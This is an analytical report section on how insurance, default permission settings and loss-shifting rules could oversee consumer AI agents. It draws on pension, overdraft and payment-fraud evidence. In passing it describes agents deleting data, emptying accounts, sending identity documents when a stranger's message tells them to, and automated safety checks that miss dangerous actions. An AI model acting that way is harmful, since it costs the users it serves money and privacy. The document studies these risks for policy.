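*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that policies explicitly cover, those they may cover without mentioning ("silent" cover), those they exclude, and those that private insurers can't easily take on. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent, mostly in cyber and liability policies. An insurer may have to pay for damage that a customer's agent causes, but it isn't overseeing the agent if it has never asked whether the customer uses one.

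Many insurers are adding AI exclusions to their ordinary business policies. Consumers in the United States filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% in a year, which helps explain the exclusions. An exclusion settles who pays, but it also removes the insurer's reason to care how safe the agent is.

Specialist policies could restore that reason by covering agents explicitly. Trout and colleagues describe this market as early and inconsistent, but think one large company could get billions of dollars of total cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. The customers are companies that make models or that build or use agents. A policy may cover the business's own losses, such as a database its agent deleted, or its legal liability to other people.

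A business with insurance may still not be covered for the failures it has least control over. Snape (2026), in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warns of exclusions and sublimits (lower caps on particular kinds of loss) for businesses that depend on outside technology. These businesses include small companies whose agents run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

### What a consumer gains

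The car owner is not a party to her provider's insurance, so the policy helps her only if the provider legally owes her money. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that providers often disclaim responsibility for losses from an agent's mistakes. If such a disclaimer is enforceable, the liability insurer owes nothing either and has no reason to ask how the agent handles registration documents.

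Ben-Shahar and Logue make the same point about ordinary products. The company that insures a manufacturer against lawsuits studies the manufacturer's designs, suppliers and quality controls, while a consumer's health insurer seldom knows which products she buys. They conclude that strict liability, which holds manufacturers liable even when they were not careless, gives oversight to the insurer that can do it better.

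A simple calculation also supports insuring the provider. Suppose each user has a 0.5% chance a year of losing $2,000 through an agent, an expected loss of $10. An inspection that prevents a fifth of these losses saves an average of $2 per user a year. It costs $100 for one user's agent, or $500,000 for a provider with a million users, which is $0.50 per user.

| | One user's policy | Provider's policy, 1 million users |
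|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | $10 | $10 million |
| Cost of inspection | $100 | $500,000 |
| Losses prevented | $2 | $2 million |

Even a perfect inspection of one user's agent would save only $10. An insurer could still sell her a policy for perhaps $15 and pay her if something went wrong, but it would have no reason to inspect her agent. Any policy meant to improve the agent has to cover the provider or another company that serves many users.

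Covering the provider does not always give the insurer a financial reason to pay for an inspection. If only one harmed user in five notices the loss and claims, the inspection saves the insurer $400,000, less than it costs. If the policy has a deductible of $25,000 per incident, which the policyholder must pay itself, the insurer would pay nothing towards 5,000 separate losses of $2,000, although they total $10 million. It would pay most of that sum if the policy counted them as one incident because they had the same cause. Few users will ever see that clause, but it could determine whether the insurer has a financial reason to prevent their losses.

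Ben-Shahar and Logue describe how eBay Motors, an online car marketplace, protected consumers more directly by offering buyers up to $50,000 if a seller defrauded them. It charged sellers for this protection, and it could charge more to sellers with bad records or expel them. An add-on store could run a similar fund and charge add-on authors according to their records. Like a store's reputation, the fund would work best for losses that users notice.

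### Two simulations of insurance for agents

Since insurers have few claims involving agents, researchers have used simulations to study how cover might work. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments that agents make. A neutral account holds the agent's fee until the job is done. If the agent must also handle the user's own money, an underwriter can offer to insure it, and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if the job fails. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges 20 cents and asks the provider for $1 in collateral. If the provider refuses, the user can cancel or go ahead without cover.

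Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs. Half involved less than about $55, though a few involved much more. On average, 15% would fail. Users estimated each provider's failure rate from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if it seemed worth the price. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the amount rose.

When the underwriter judged every risk correctly and charged exactly the expected payout, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. Adding 10% to premiums left it with $3,419. With doubled premiums, users bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

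The 61% leaves out the premiums that users paid, so it overstates how much better off they were. The debt is also weak evidence by itself, because an underwriter whose premiums equal expected payouts should break even on average, and this one may just have been unlucky in that run. The general point is still right, because an insurer that adds no margin has no reserve to cover bad luck and no money for staff or inspections.

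More worryingly, one underwriter failed to recognise risky jobs and charged too little, so users bought cover for 82% of jobs and it ended $67,483 in debt. User losses fell by as much as 91% in some of these tests. Such an insurer would look generous and popular, and users would have no way to tell that it was running out of money.

Besides paying for harm, the underwriter prevented roughly 15% to 20% of failures by demanding collateral, which kept some risky jobs from going ahead. However, the design leaves the user to decide whether to buy cover and whether to proceed without it. An end user who can't judge an agent's actions will probably struggle with these decisions too, because they also require judging risk. Two of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code.

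Xu and colleagues instead study how to set the price of insurance. They argue that an insurer should not charge every customer of an agent the same amount, because an action that is harmless in a test system could be ruinous at a bank. Their method applies fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions, scoring each action on features such as how hard it is to undo and how much it could affect. An action that only reads data scores zero. The method then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim.

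In 25,000 simulated tasks, a single price for all customers was wrong by $17,700 per task on average, compared with $569 for the new method. The comparison is biased toward the new method because Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses from the same records and customer details that the method used to set prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of these calculations unchanged, but no one has confirmed the amounts against an insurer's claims data.

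The single price also led to adverse selection in the simulation, as low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task and left.

Accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, since a premium only changes who pays. Those losses fell when the insurer also used the records to decide which actions to review or isolate before they took effect. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, this cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3% for the same protection. An insurer that does this is close to running a supervisory agent, except that it pays for the losses it fails to prevent.

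Xu and colleagues also found that accurate prices did not keep the insurer solvent. Even with a moderate extra charge for very large losses, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of their tests. A much larger charge raised that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

Their method has a serious limitation for products like Muse and Dots because it needs an agent with a defined role, fixed permissions and many comparable past tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can't defensibly price an unrestricted general-purpose agent this way. A provider might get round this by dividing its agent into narrower roles. For example, insurance could cover "selling one car through one marketplace" as long as the agent could not send identity documents or accept less than the owner's minimum price. The insurer's requirement would then become a default policy, and the owner would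 benefit without having to know the insurance existed.

### When one fault reaches every user

An insurer's losses normally become more predictable as it adds customers, because one customer's losses are mostly unrelated to another's. This is no longer true if one faulty update can harm a million users on the same day. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business AI deployments, so even an insurer with customers in many industries could face a single failure that affects most of them.

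Two cases have the same million users, each with an expected loss of $10 a year. In the first, all losses are independent. In the second, half of the expected loss comes from a shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and costs a quarter of all users $2,000 each.

| | Independent losses | Half the risk from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per user | $10 | $10 |
| Total losses in a typical year | About $10 million | About $5 million |
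| Total losses in a 1-in-100 year | About $10.3 million | About $505 million |

With independent losses, a premium of $11 would cover the claims in almost any year. With the shared fault, the insurer would need access to about $500 million, and signing up more users would not help. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of users grows, the variance of the average loss approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*d*², where *q* is the chance of a shared failure and *d* is the extra average loss per user when it happens. Here *q* is 1% and *d* is $500, so the standard deviation is about $50 per user, compared with 14 cents when the losses are independent.

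Insurers would get little warning from past claims. There is an 82% chance that 20 years would pass without the shared fault, and in each of those years a $10 premium would look twice as high as necessary. A competitor could charge $6, attract most of the customers and appear well run for decades. Cyber insurers have already cut prices while losses were rising, so insurers probably wouldn't show more restraint over a loss that nobody has seen.

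Insurers can protect themselves by capping or excluding cover for shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies for agent companies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model's provider, at least for now. This keeps the insurer solvent, but it removes cover for the event that would harm the most users. It also leaves the insurer with little reason to look for shared faults. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because someone would have to work out from the agent's records whether the model or the company using it had caused the loss.

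The largest providers could probably pay for such a failure themselves. A loss of $505 million would be serious for Meta but would not bankrupt it, whereas it would be far more than enough to bankrupt most small agent companies. For a company of Meta's size, liability might therefore provide much of the incentive without an insurer.

One possible model is the American nuclear industry after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share records of incidents, and an insurer they jointly owned gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents became much rarer, according to Trout and colleagues, who suggest a similar body for companies that develop advanced AI models. Because its members would share each other's losses, it would have less reason than an ordinary insurer to win business by relaxing its conditions. But an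 agent provider may lose very little when its agent empties a user's bank account, whereas a nuclear operator loses its own plant in a meltdown. Providers would have as strong a reason as nuclear operators to inspect each other only if they had to repay the user.

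## Field evidence on default settings

An insurer that demands a spending cap is asking the provider to change its default policy. Defaults take effect without any decision from the user, so they suit people who can't judge an agent's risks. But users can usually change them, and evidence from pensions and banking suggests that how often they do depends heavily on whether a company profits from the change.

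### What a default policy can fix

While the agent sells the car, a default policy could let it read and post in the marketplace but keep it out of the owner's mailbox. The policy could cap spending at $50, enough for an advertisement, and stop the agent from sending identity documents to anyone. It could also delay any acceptance of an offer by an hour, so the owner has time to withdraw it, and specify which other actions need her approval.

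Some of these limits are firmer than others. An agent with no connection to its owner's bank can't transfer her money, even if a stranger sends it a message telling it to. A rule learned in training is less dependable. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it refused 89% of such tasks in tests, and 97% of prohibited ones such as gambling. It asked for confirmation before every financial transaction tested, but before only 91% of all actions that required confirmation, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate.

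ChatGPT agent also had a "Watch Mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive while it was logged in to an email or bank account. An agent such as Dots, which keeps working between conversations, can't depend on its user watching.

### How current defaults differ

Today's agents differ mainly in how often they ask.

| Agent or feature | What goes ahead by default | When the user has to approve |
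|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Actions that OpenAI classes as low-risk | Higher-risk actions, some of which ChatGPT refuses outright |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Nothing | Every purchase |
| Muse | Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised | Sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases |
| Mistral's Work | Steps that change nothing in a connected service | Anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes |
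| Claude apps (Pro, Max and Team plans) | Actions that an automated check judges safe | Some of the actions that the check has blocked |

The ChatGPT setting is the third of four levels in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks about everything, and at the second, it asks about everything except reading. Users cannot set the loosest level, "Allow all actions", for the whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a single app. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing identity information. The car owner's registration document should therefore trigger a question or a refusal.

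ChatGPT Wallet has a stricter rule. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Mistral's rule for its agent, Work, is similarly strict and requires the user to approve every change to an outside service (Mistral, *Safety and approvals*). These rules give users more chances to stop a mistake, but also more prompts that they might approve without reading.

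Dots can look through connected apps unprompted between conversations, but this research is read-only, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what else a dot may do on its own. The read-only limit prevents unrequested messages and purchases, but the dot can still see whatever is in the mailbox.

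Several of these products let users opt out of the default at the moment it applies. A ChatGPT approval prompt can include a button to allow all future low-risk actions, and sometimes one marked "Always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" as a lasting permission to people whose employer manages their account, so private individuals, who have no IT department to advise them, get the riskier button. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, when Codex asks for permission, it may also propose a standing rule that would allow similar commands.

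### Automatic pension enrolment

The best-known success for defaults comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, its employees had to sign up for its 401(k) plan, a retirement account that they pay into from their wages. The company then began enrolling new employees automatically unless they declined. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. It found that 86% of the later group were in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group.

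The company dropped a one-year waiting period at the same time, but this seems to have made little difference. Among employees hired before automatic enrolment, about 49% joined whether or not they had to wait a year. Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gap between pay levels, across which participation ranged from 13% to 68% before the change and from 80% to 95% after it.

The default affected both whether and how much people saved. The company enrolled everyone at 3% of pay, and 76% of the new participants stayed at that rate, although only 11% of participants in the earlier group had chosen it. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. The average across all employees in each group, including those who saved nothing, still rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. But Madrian and Shea's figures imply that at least 12% of the new employees saved 3% but would otherwise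 have chosen a different rate, usually a higher one.

Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice from the company. The same could happen with an agent. If Wallet suggested a monthly spending cap of $500, many people who would have picked $200 themselves might leave it at $500 and assume OpenAI had a good reason for the figure.

### The overdraft rule

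American regulators cited the pension research when they tried to protect bank customers in the same way. Most banks had let customers spend more than was in their accounts and then charged them a fee. The median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27, according to *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013). The 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees.

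A rule that took effect in 2010 let banks charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card purchases only if the customer had signed up for overdraft cover. If the customer had no cover, the bank would decline the payment at no charge. The regulators expected banks to resist, so the rule required customers to agree actively and banks to keep other account terms the same for those who didn't sign up.

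Banks then made signing up very easy. They sent stamped reply cards, put a button on cash machine screens, and telephoned customers who had often overdrawn. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked to accept or reject the cover. In one survey, almost half of those who signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Sixty per cent of those who signed up did so partly because they mistakenly believed they would otherwise be charged a fee for declined card payments.

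At one large bank, the customers whom the rule most needed to protect were the most likely to give up its protection.

| Overdrafts per year before the rule | Signed up for cover by November 2010 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 21% |
| 4 to 9 | 41% |
| 10 or more | 53% |

The default had some effect. Across a small set of large banks, only 15% of all accounts had signed up for overdraft cover by the end of 2010, so most customers kept the default. But by 2012 some of those banks were signing up more than half of their new customers, and community banks that offered cover reported that 60% of all their accounts had signed up. By one estimate, banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%. That total includes fees on cheques, to which the rule didn't apply.

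Survey evidence suggests that many frequent overdrafters did not value the cover they had signed up for. More than three quarters of people who had overdrawn in the previous year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee, as did over half of those who had overdrawn more than ten times. Over half of the people who had paid one of these fees didn't believe they had ever signed up.

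### Why one default held and the other slipped

Willis argues that the crucial difference is whether the parties' interests align. The employer, the company running the pension plan and most employees all gained when more people saved, so nobody tried to talk employees out of it. Most customers never overdrew, so banks lost nothing when those customers kept the overdraft default. But banks stood to lose a lot of fees if frequent overdrafters kept it, and they controlled the forms, screens and phone calls customers used to make the decision.

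Willis lists four conditions under which a protective default is likely to fail: a motivated company opposes it, the company has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and consumers are unsure what they want. The last two were also present in the pension case, where they helped keep people in the default. Confused people tend to stay with a default if nobody pushes them to leave it, but they are also easier to persuade. Two cases can't establish a general law, and pensions differ from overdrafts in other ways. But the banks' methods show fairly directly how a company can undo a default while mostly following the letter of the rules.

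An agent's provider has even better access to its users than a bank does, because it designs the prompt and can change it at any time. Its users are also likely to be confused about permissions. Whether the provider opposes a default limit depends on what the limit restricts. The provider has good reason to keep users on a default that stops the agent from deleting their photographs, because such deletions bring complaints and bad publicity. It has much less reason to keep them on a low spending cap if it earns a share of each purchase.

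### How programmers loosened Claude Code's settings

Claude Code originally asked before running commands by default. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule of their own to let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Even on the most cautious reading of Anthropic's breakdown, about a quarter of active users had a rule that allowed almost any command.

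62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 62% overstates how many users were reckless, because it is sensible to stop an agent from asking about one harmless command. The session figure is more worrying, though relatively few heavy users could account for much of it.

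These users were mostly programmers, who may be more willing to change settings than Muse's or Dots' users, and some will have understood and accepted the risk. But they left the default without a marketing campaign to persuade them. The prompts interrupted their work, users approved nearly all of them anyway, and one click would turn them off. The bank customers who signed up to end the phone calls had a similar reason.

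The more often a default setting prompts users for approval, the more chances they have to switch away from it. If each user has a 1% chance of choosing "always allow" every time a prompt offers it, half of them will have chosen it after 69 prompts. That takes a week at ten prompts a day, but about eight months at two a week.

### Automated checking becomes the default

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending the change to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. People who had already chosen a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Defaults fixed by a team's administrator stayed in place. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers on these plans for the check's extra computing.

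Auto mode removes a safeguard for users who had read every prompt carefully and adds one for users who had turned the checks off. It also suspends the broad rules that users had written for themselves. The overall effect on safety depends on how many users of each kind accepted the new default. Anthropic's June figures predate the change, so they can't be used to determine that effect.

Users will probably keep auto mode more often than they kept the old default, because it interrupts them less. Anthropic also benefits. It says that employees of its business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although those who chose it may already have been more productive. This makes auto mode more like the pension plan than the overdraft rule. But the pension plan shows that people will also stay with a default set at the wrong level. Auto mode still misses some dangerous actions,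 and a user who never sees a prompt is unlikely to ask whether the check should be stricter.

### Who should set the defaults

The provider knows most about what its agent does and can correct a bad default for millions of people in a day, so it is a reasonable choice to set limits that prevent conspicuous damage, such as deleted files. It is a less suitable choice to set spending limits if, like Meta, it plans to earn a share of its users' purchases. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout feature charged sellers a small fee on each completed purchase.

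This will matter more if users stop approving each purchase. OpenAI expects that users will eventually let the agent buy things on its own, within limits on spending, categories of goods or periods of time. Whoever proposes those limits will then strongly influence how much people spend.

A payment company could set the cap instead. When a Wallet user approves a purchase, the card network issues a token that stands in for the real card, so it could enforce the cap by refusing to issue tokens for larger amounts, even if the agent made a mistake. But card companies also earn money from purchases. A public regulator doesn't, though it would react more slowly and know less about the product. It may be most practical for a regulator to set a few outer limits, such as the highest cap a provider may suggest, and for providers to choose the defaults within them.

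Rules about how people leave a default matter as much as the default itself. Willis considers requiring customers to spend some time under the default before they can opt out, and requiring them to opt out through an intermediary. She doubts these rules would be enough where a company has the motive and the means to move people out of the default, and thinks regulators would usually need to restrict the harmful practice directly.

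An agent's permissions can expire when the task ends, a remedy that overdraft cover lacked. Muse's permissions do so if the user limits them that way. If expiry were the default, the car owner who clicked "always allow" during a busy afternoon would return to the safer setting once she had sold the car.

### Limits that users cannot remove

Businesses can already prevent their staff from loosening an agent's settings. Administrators of an AI assistant from the data analysis software company Posit can forbid an action so that "no approval, mode, or setting gets past it", according to the company's *Permissions & Trust*. They can also require a person to answer certain prompts, even if the user has chosen a mode that normally approves everything. Private users have no administrator to set such limits, even though they are less likely to have expert help.

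Consumer products have some fixed limits. A saved approval in ChatGPT doesn't override OpenAI's safety protections, and Wallet and Dots are only for adults. In auto mode, Claude Code's checker should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. But the user can get around this limit by switching to another mode or running the command herself.

The overdraft evidence is the strongest argument for going further, because the people most at risk were the most likely to give up their protection. Applying stricter limits only to vulnerable users would require the provider to identify them, perhaps from signs of debt, illness or confusion in their messages. That would be intrusive and would miss people whose difficulties don't show. Applying a few fixed limits to everyone would be simpler. These limits would cover dangerous actions that few people need an agent to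 perform. Sending identity documents to strangers and moving money to a new recipient are good candidates.

The usual objection to such limits, that they take choices away from competent adults, is weaker for agents than for most products, because the user can still do the same thing herself. If the car owner wants to send her registration document to the buyer, she can attach it to an email in a minute or two. Doing it by hand also gives her time to consider why he wants it.

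A fixed ban is harder on people who use an agent because they can't easily do the task themselves, such as someone who is blind or has severe arthritis. They could lose the independence that the agent gave them. A better rule in these cases would be a waiting period or approval by a second person whom the user has chosen in advance. Either would also help against a fraudster who is on the phone telling the user which settings to change, provided that the user can't remove the safeguard during the call.

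## What happened when losses were moved from consumers to companies

A provider has little reason to improve a bad default if its users bear the resulting losses. Loss shifting, a rule that makes a company bear a given kind of loss instead of the consumer, could give it one. Payment markets have tried this several times, and the losses before and after each change give some evidence of whether companies oversee better once they have to pay. The evidence is imperfect because most of these rules applied to the whole market at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

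### The American limit on card losses

In 1970 Congress limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 gave debit card holders weaker protection. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing owes at most $50, and one who takes longer can owe up to $500. If she doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days after her statement arrives, she can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

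The effect on fraud is hard to measure. Card issuers began using neural networks to spot unusual purchases in the early 1990s, about 20 years after the limit on cardholders' losses. The limit gave them a reason to want such software, but they also needed cheap computing and a lot of data.

In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore point out that an American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was cheating, whereas British banks could more easily insist that their systems were secure and blame the customer. Anderson and Moore argue that this made British banks careless and led to an epidemic of fraud. The two banking systems also differed in other ways, so this is suggestive evidence at best, but it counts against the idea that protecting customers must increase fraud.

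Shoppers still pay for the protection indirectly. When the Federal Reserve capped large banks' debit card fees in 2011, it let them include 0.05% of each purchase for fraud losses and one more cent for fraud prevention. On a $100 purchase, that is six cents, which the shop pays and probably recovers through its prices.

### The chip-card deadline of 2015

Thieves could copy the magnetic stripe on an American card and use the copy in a shop. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each purchase. Until October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from a counterfeit. From 1 October, the main card networks put the loss on the shop's side if the card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the issuing bank still paid. Customers were protected throughout, so the change moved losses only between companies.

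Visa reported that counterfeit losses at shops that had upgraded to chip readers were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Across all American shops, including those that hadn't upgraded, they fell by 62%. Chips would have stopped counterfeits whoever paid for the losses, so the rule could only have helped by getting banks and shops to adopt them sooner. It probably did, since chips had been common in Europe for years while American companies waited for one another. But the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 also put pressure on American companies to adopt chips.

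Much of the fraud moved online, where chips don't prevent it. Federal Reserve figures show that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase was fraud that had moved from stores, but total card fraud did not fall that year.

Shops also objected that they could be liable for losses they could not prevent. Some had bought chip terminals but bore counterfeit losses while they waited for the payment industry to certify the terminals. Petrol stations, whose pumps were expensive to replace, had until 2021.

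### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Neither American rule helps someone if a fraudster persuades her to send the money herself, because she authorised the payment. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Some British banks refunded victims under a voluntary code before the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory on 7 October 2024.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim |
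| Who pays | Half from the victim's bank, half from the bank that received the money |
| Deduction | Up to £100, if the bank chooses |
| Grounds for refusal | The customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent |
| Time limit | 13 months |
| Not covered | Card payments, international transfers, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with sellers |

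City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* notes that banks may choose to refund more than the limit. The PSR had planned a £415,000 limit but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit has made little difference, since more than 99% of refundable claims fall below it. Banks can't use the negligence exception against customers whose vulnerability made them easier to deceive.

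Making the receiving bank pay half was probably the most important change. The victim's bank sees a customer making one payment, but the receiving bank may see a new account that takes in money from strangers and is emptied within minutes. The receiving bank can often prevent the fraud more easily than the victim can, but it had much less reason to try before the rule.

The PSR hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that banks had strengthened their checks most where their liability had grown most. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code calculated how much it might owe, and its chief executive led a review of its controls. It then began holding risky payments before release and monitoring incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

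The PSR had also tried publicity, publishing figures from October 2023 on how well the largest banking groups handled these scams. Banks used the figures to compare their performance, but Frontier Economics found little sign that publication led them to spend more on preventing scams, and no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. This suggests that ratings alone may not be enough to oversee AI agents.

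### How much of the fall the rule caused

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams over the main bank transfer system was 21% (£73 million) lower in the year after the rule than in 2023, after allowing for the usual summer peak in scams. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in payments doesn't explain the result.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had to infer its effect from how the changes differed between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. This fits the theory that firms with more to lose do more to prevent fraud. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next whatever they do, and weak firms also had more easy improvements to make. The interviews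 are therefore important supporting evidence, although banks may have partly told the regulator's consultants what they thought the regulator wanted to hear.

The comparison with 2023 could also understate the effect, because scams might have grown without the rule as criminals gained better AI tools.

More recent figures look much worse. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, recorded £316 million of APP fraud in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, and cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures include international payments and business victims. Some of the losses also date from much earlier, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case and victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them.

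But late reporting can't easily explain the rise in cases. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and most buyers notice that fairly soon. Frontier Economics had already seen small scams increase in spring and summer 2025. The rule seems to have reduced the value of scams in its first year, but nobody has shown that the reduction lasted.

### How much money victims get back

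Three official or industry figures give different answers because each covers a different set of losses.

| Source | Losses counted | Share refunded |
|---|---|---|
| PSR | Claims that banks accepted as refundable, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% (£316 million) |
| Frontier Economics | Confirmed scams over the main domestic transfer system | 54% before the rule, 65% after |
| UK Finance | All APP fraud, first half of 2026 | 65% (£206 million) |

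The 88% figure from the PSR (2026) measures how banks treat the claims they accept. The other two figures better reflect what victims can expect, because they also include many losses that the rule leaves out. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94% in the evaluation, although differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap. In a January 2025 survey, only half of scam victims had asked for their money back.

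The PSR is considering changes and planned a formal consultation for December 2026, partly because victims' outcomes remain so inconsistent, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

### Careless customers, costs and displacement

Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and claims they could show were invented made up 0.5% of all claims by value. These figures are reassuring, but they are weak evidence against the standard objection that refunds make people less careful. Only 24% of consumers surveyed knew the rule existed, and a refund can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. Banks also told the evaluators that the negligence exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless, though one firm used it in more than a quarter of cases and others never did.

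Banks spent no more on refunds in total than before, because they refunded a higher share of a smaller amount of fraud. But they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and other administration. The evaluation doesn't show whether banks passed these costs on to customers. The change in refund costs was below 0.5% of revenue for most firms but 2.6% for one, which could be a serious burden for a small company.

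Better checks also seem to have made some payments slower or harder to send, mainly those banks considered riskier, such as payments abroad or to crypto exchanges. Use of the transfer system kept growing, so most customers evidently accepted the inconvenience. But neither the PSR nor the evaluators report a false alarm rate.

The extra costs could exceed the reduction in fraud if fraudsters moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Personal losses on international transfers, which are not covered, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Which? also points to growth in scams where both accounts are at the same bank, which the compulsory scheme excludes. If the whole £39 million increase in international losses came from fraudsters avoiding the rule, the net reduction in fraud would be only £34 million a year, less than the extra costs. This assumption is pessimistic, since international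 scams might have grown anyway. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoided, and it uses an annual fall of £73 million, which would be £91 million if scams reported late fell at the same rate as the rest.

Banks make a different complaint. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says refunds have helped victims, but that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Two thirds of APP cases in 2025 began online, yet only banks have to repay the victims. UK Finance has an interest in sharing the bill, but its argument is reasonable. A bank can stop a payment to a fake seller, while a marketplace or social network could remove the seller before anyone tries to pay. The PSR plans to publish data showing which platforms fraudsters use.

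### Children's purchases at Apple, Google and Amazon

Between 2014 and 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made three app stores return money that children had spent inside games. The children typically used a parent's device, and the store charged the parent's saved card.

| Company | How a child could spend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | A parent's password also opened a 15-minute window for further purchases | January 2014 settlement, at least $32.5 million in refunds |
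| Google | At first no password, then a password that opened a 30-minute window | September 2014 settlement, at least $19 million in refunds |
| Amazon | At first no password, then passwords for only some purchases | Court ruling against Amazon in 2016, more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds from 2017 |

Apple didn't tell parents about the window, so a parent who approved one purchase could be charged for many. One parent told Apple that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*. The stores took a commission on each purchase, so they earned money from a default that harmed their customers.

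The FTC relied on its power to stop unfair business practices. It argued that parents had suffered substantial harm, that they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that other benefits didn't outweigh it. The settlements required Apple and Google to get the account holder's informed consent either to each charge or to a set of charges that the account holder could later stop.

These cases changed the stores' defaults, but other pressures also contributed. Apple had tightened its password rules in 2011 after bad publicity, and in 2013 it settled a private lawsuit over the same charges. Amazon changed its system in June 2014, a few weeks before the FTC sued. The timing suggests that the threat of a lawsuit mattered. No one has published a measurement of how many unwanted purchases the new rules prevented.

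One FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, voted against the Apple settlement. He argued that the window was convenient for most users and that the agency hadn't weighed that convenience against the harm to a small share of them. His objection also applies to agents, since an agent that asks before every purchase is less useful. But Apple could have kept the window and told parents about it.

Refunds that customers have to claim also miss some people who lost money. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had emailed 28 million customers about the earlier private settlement and received 37,000 claims. Many of the 28 million had probably lost nothing, but others may have ignored the email or never noticed the charges.

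### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the car owner gives her agent her card and asks it to buy one advertisement, but it buys a $400 package. Under the American rules, her protection depends largely on whether the payment was unauthorised. She let the agent pay, although she did not want the package.

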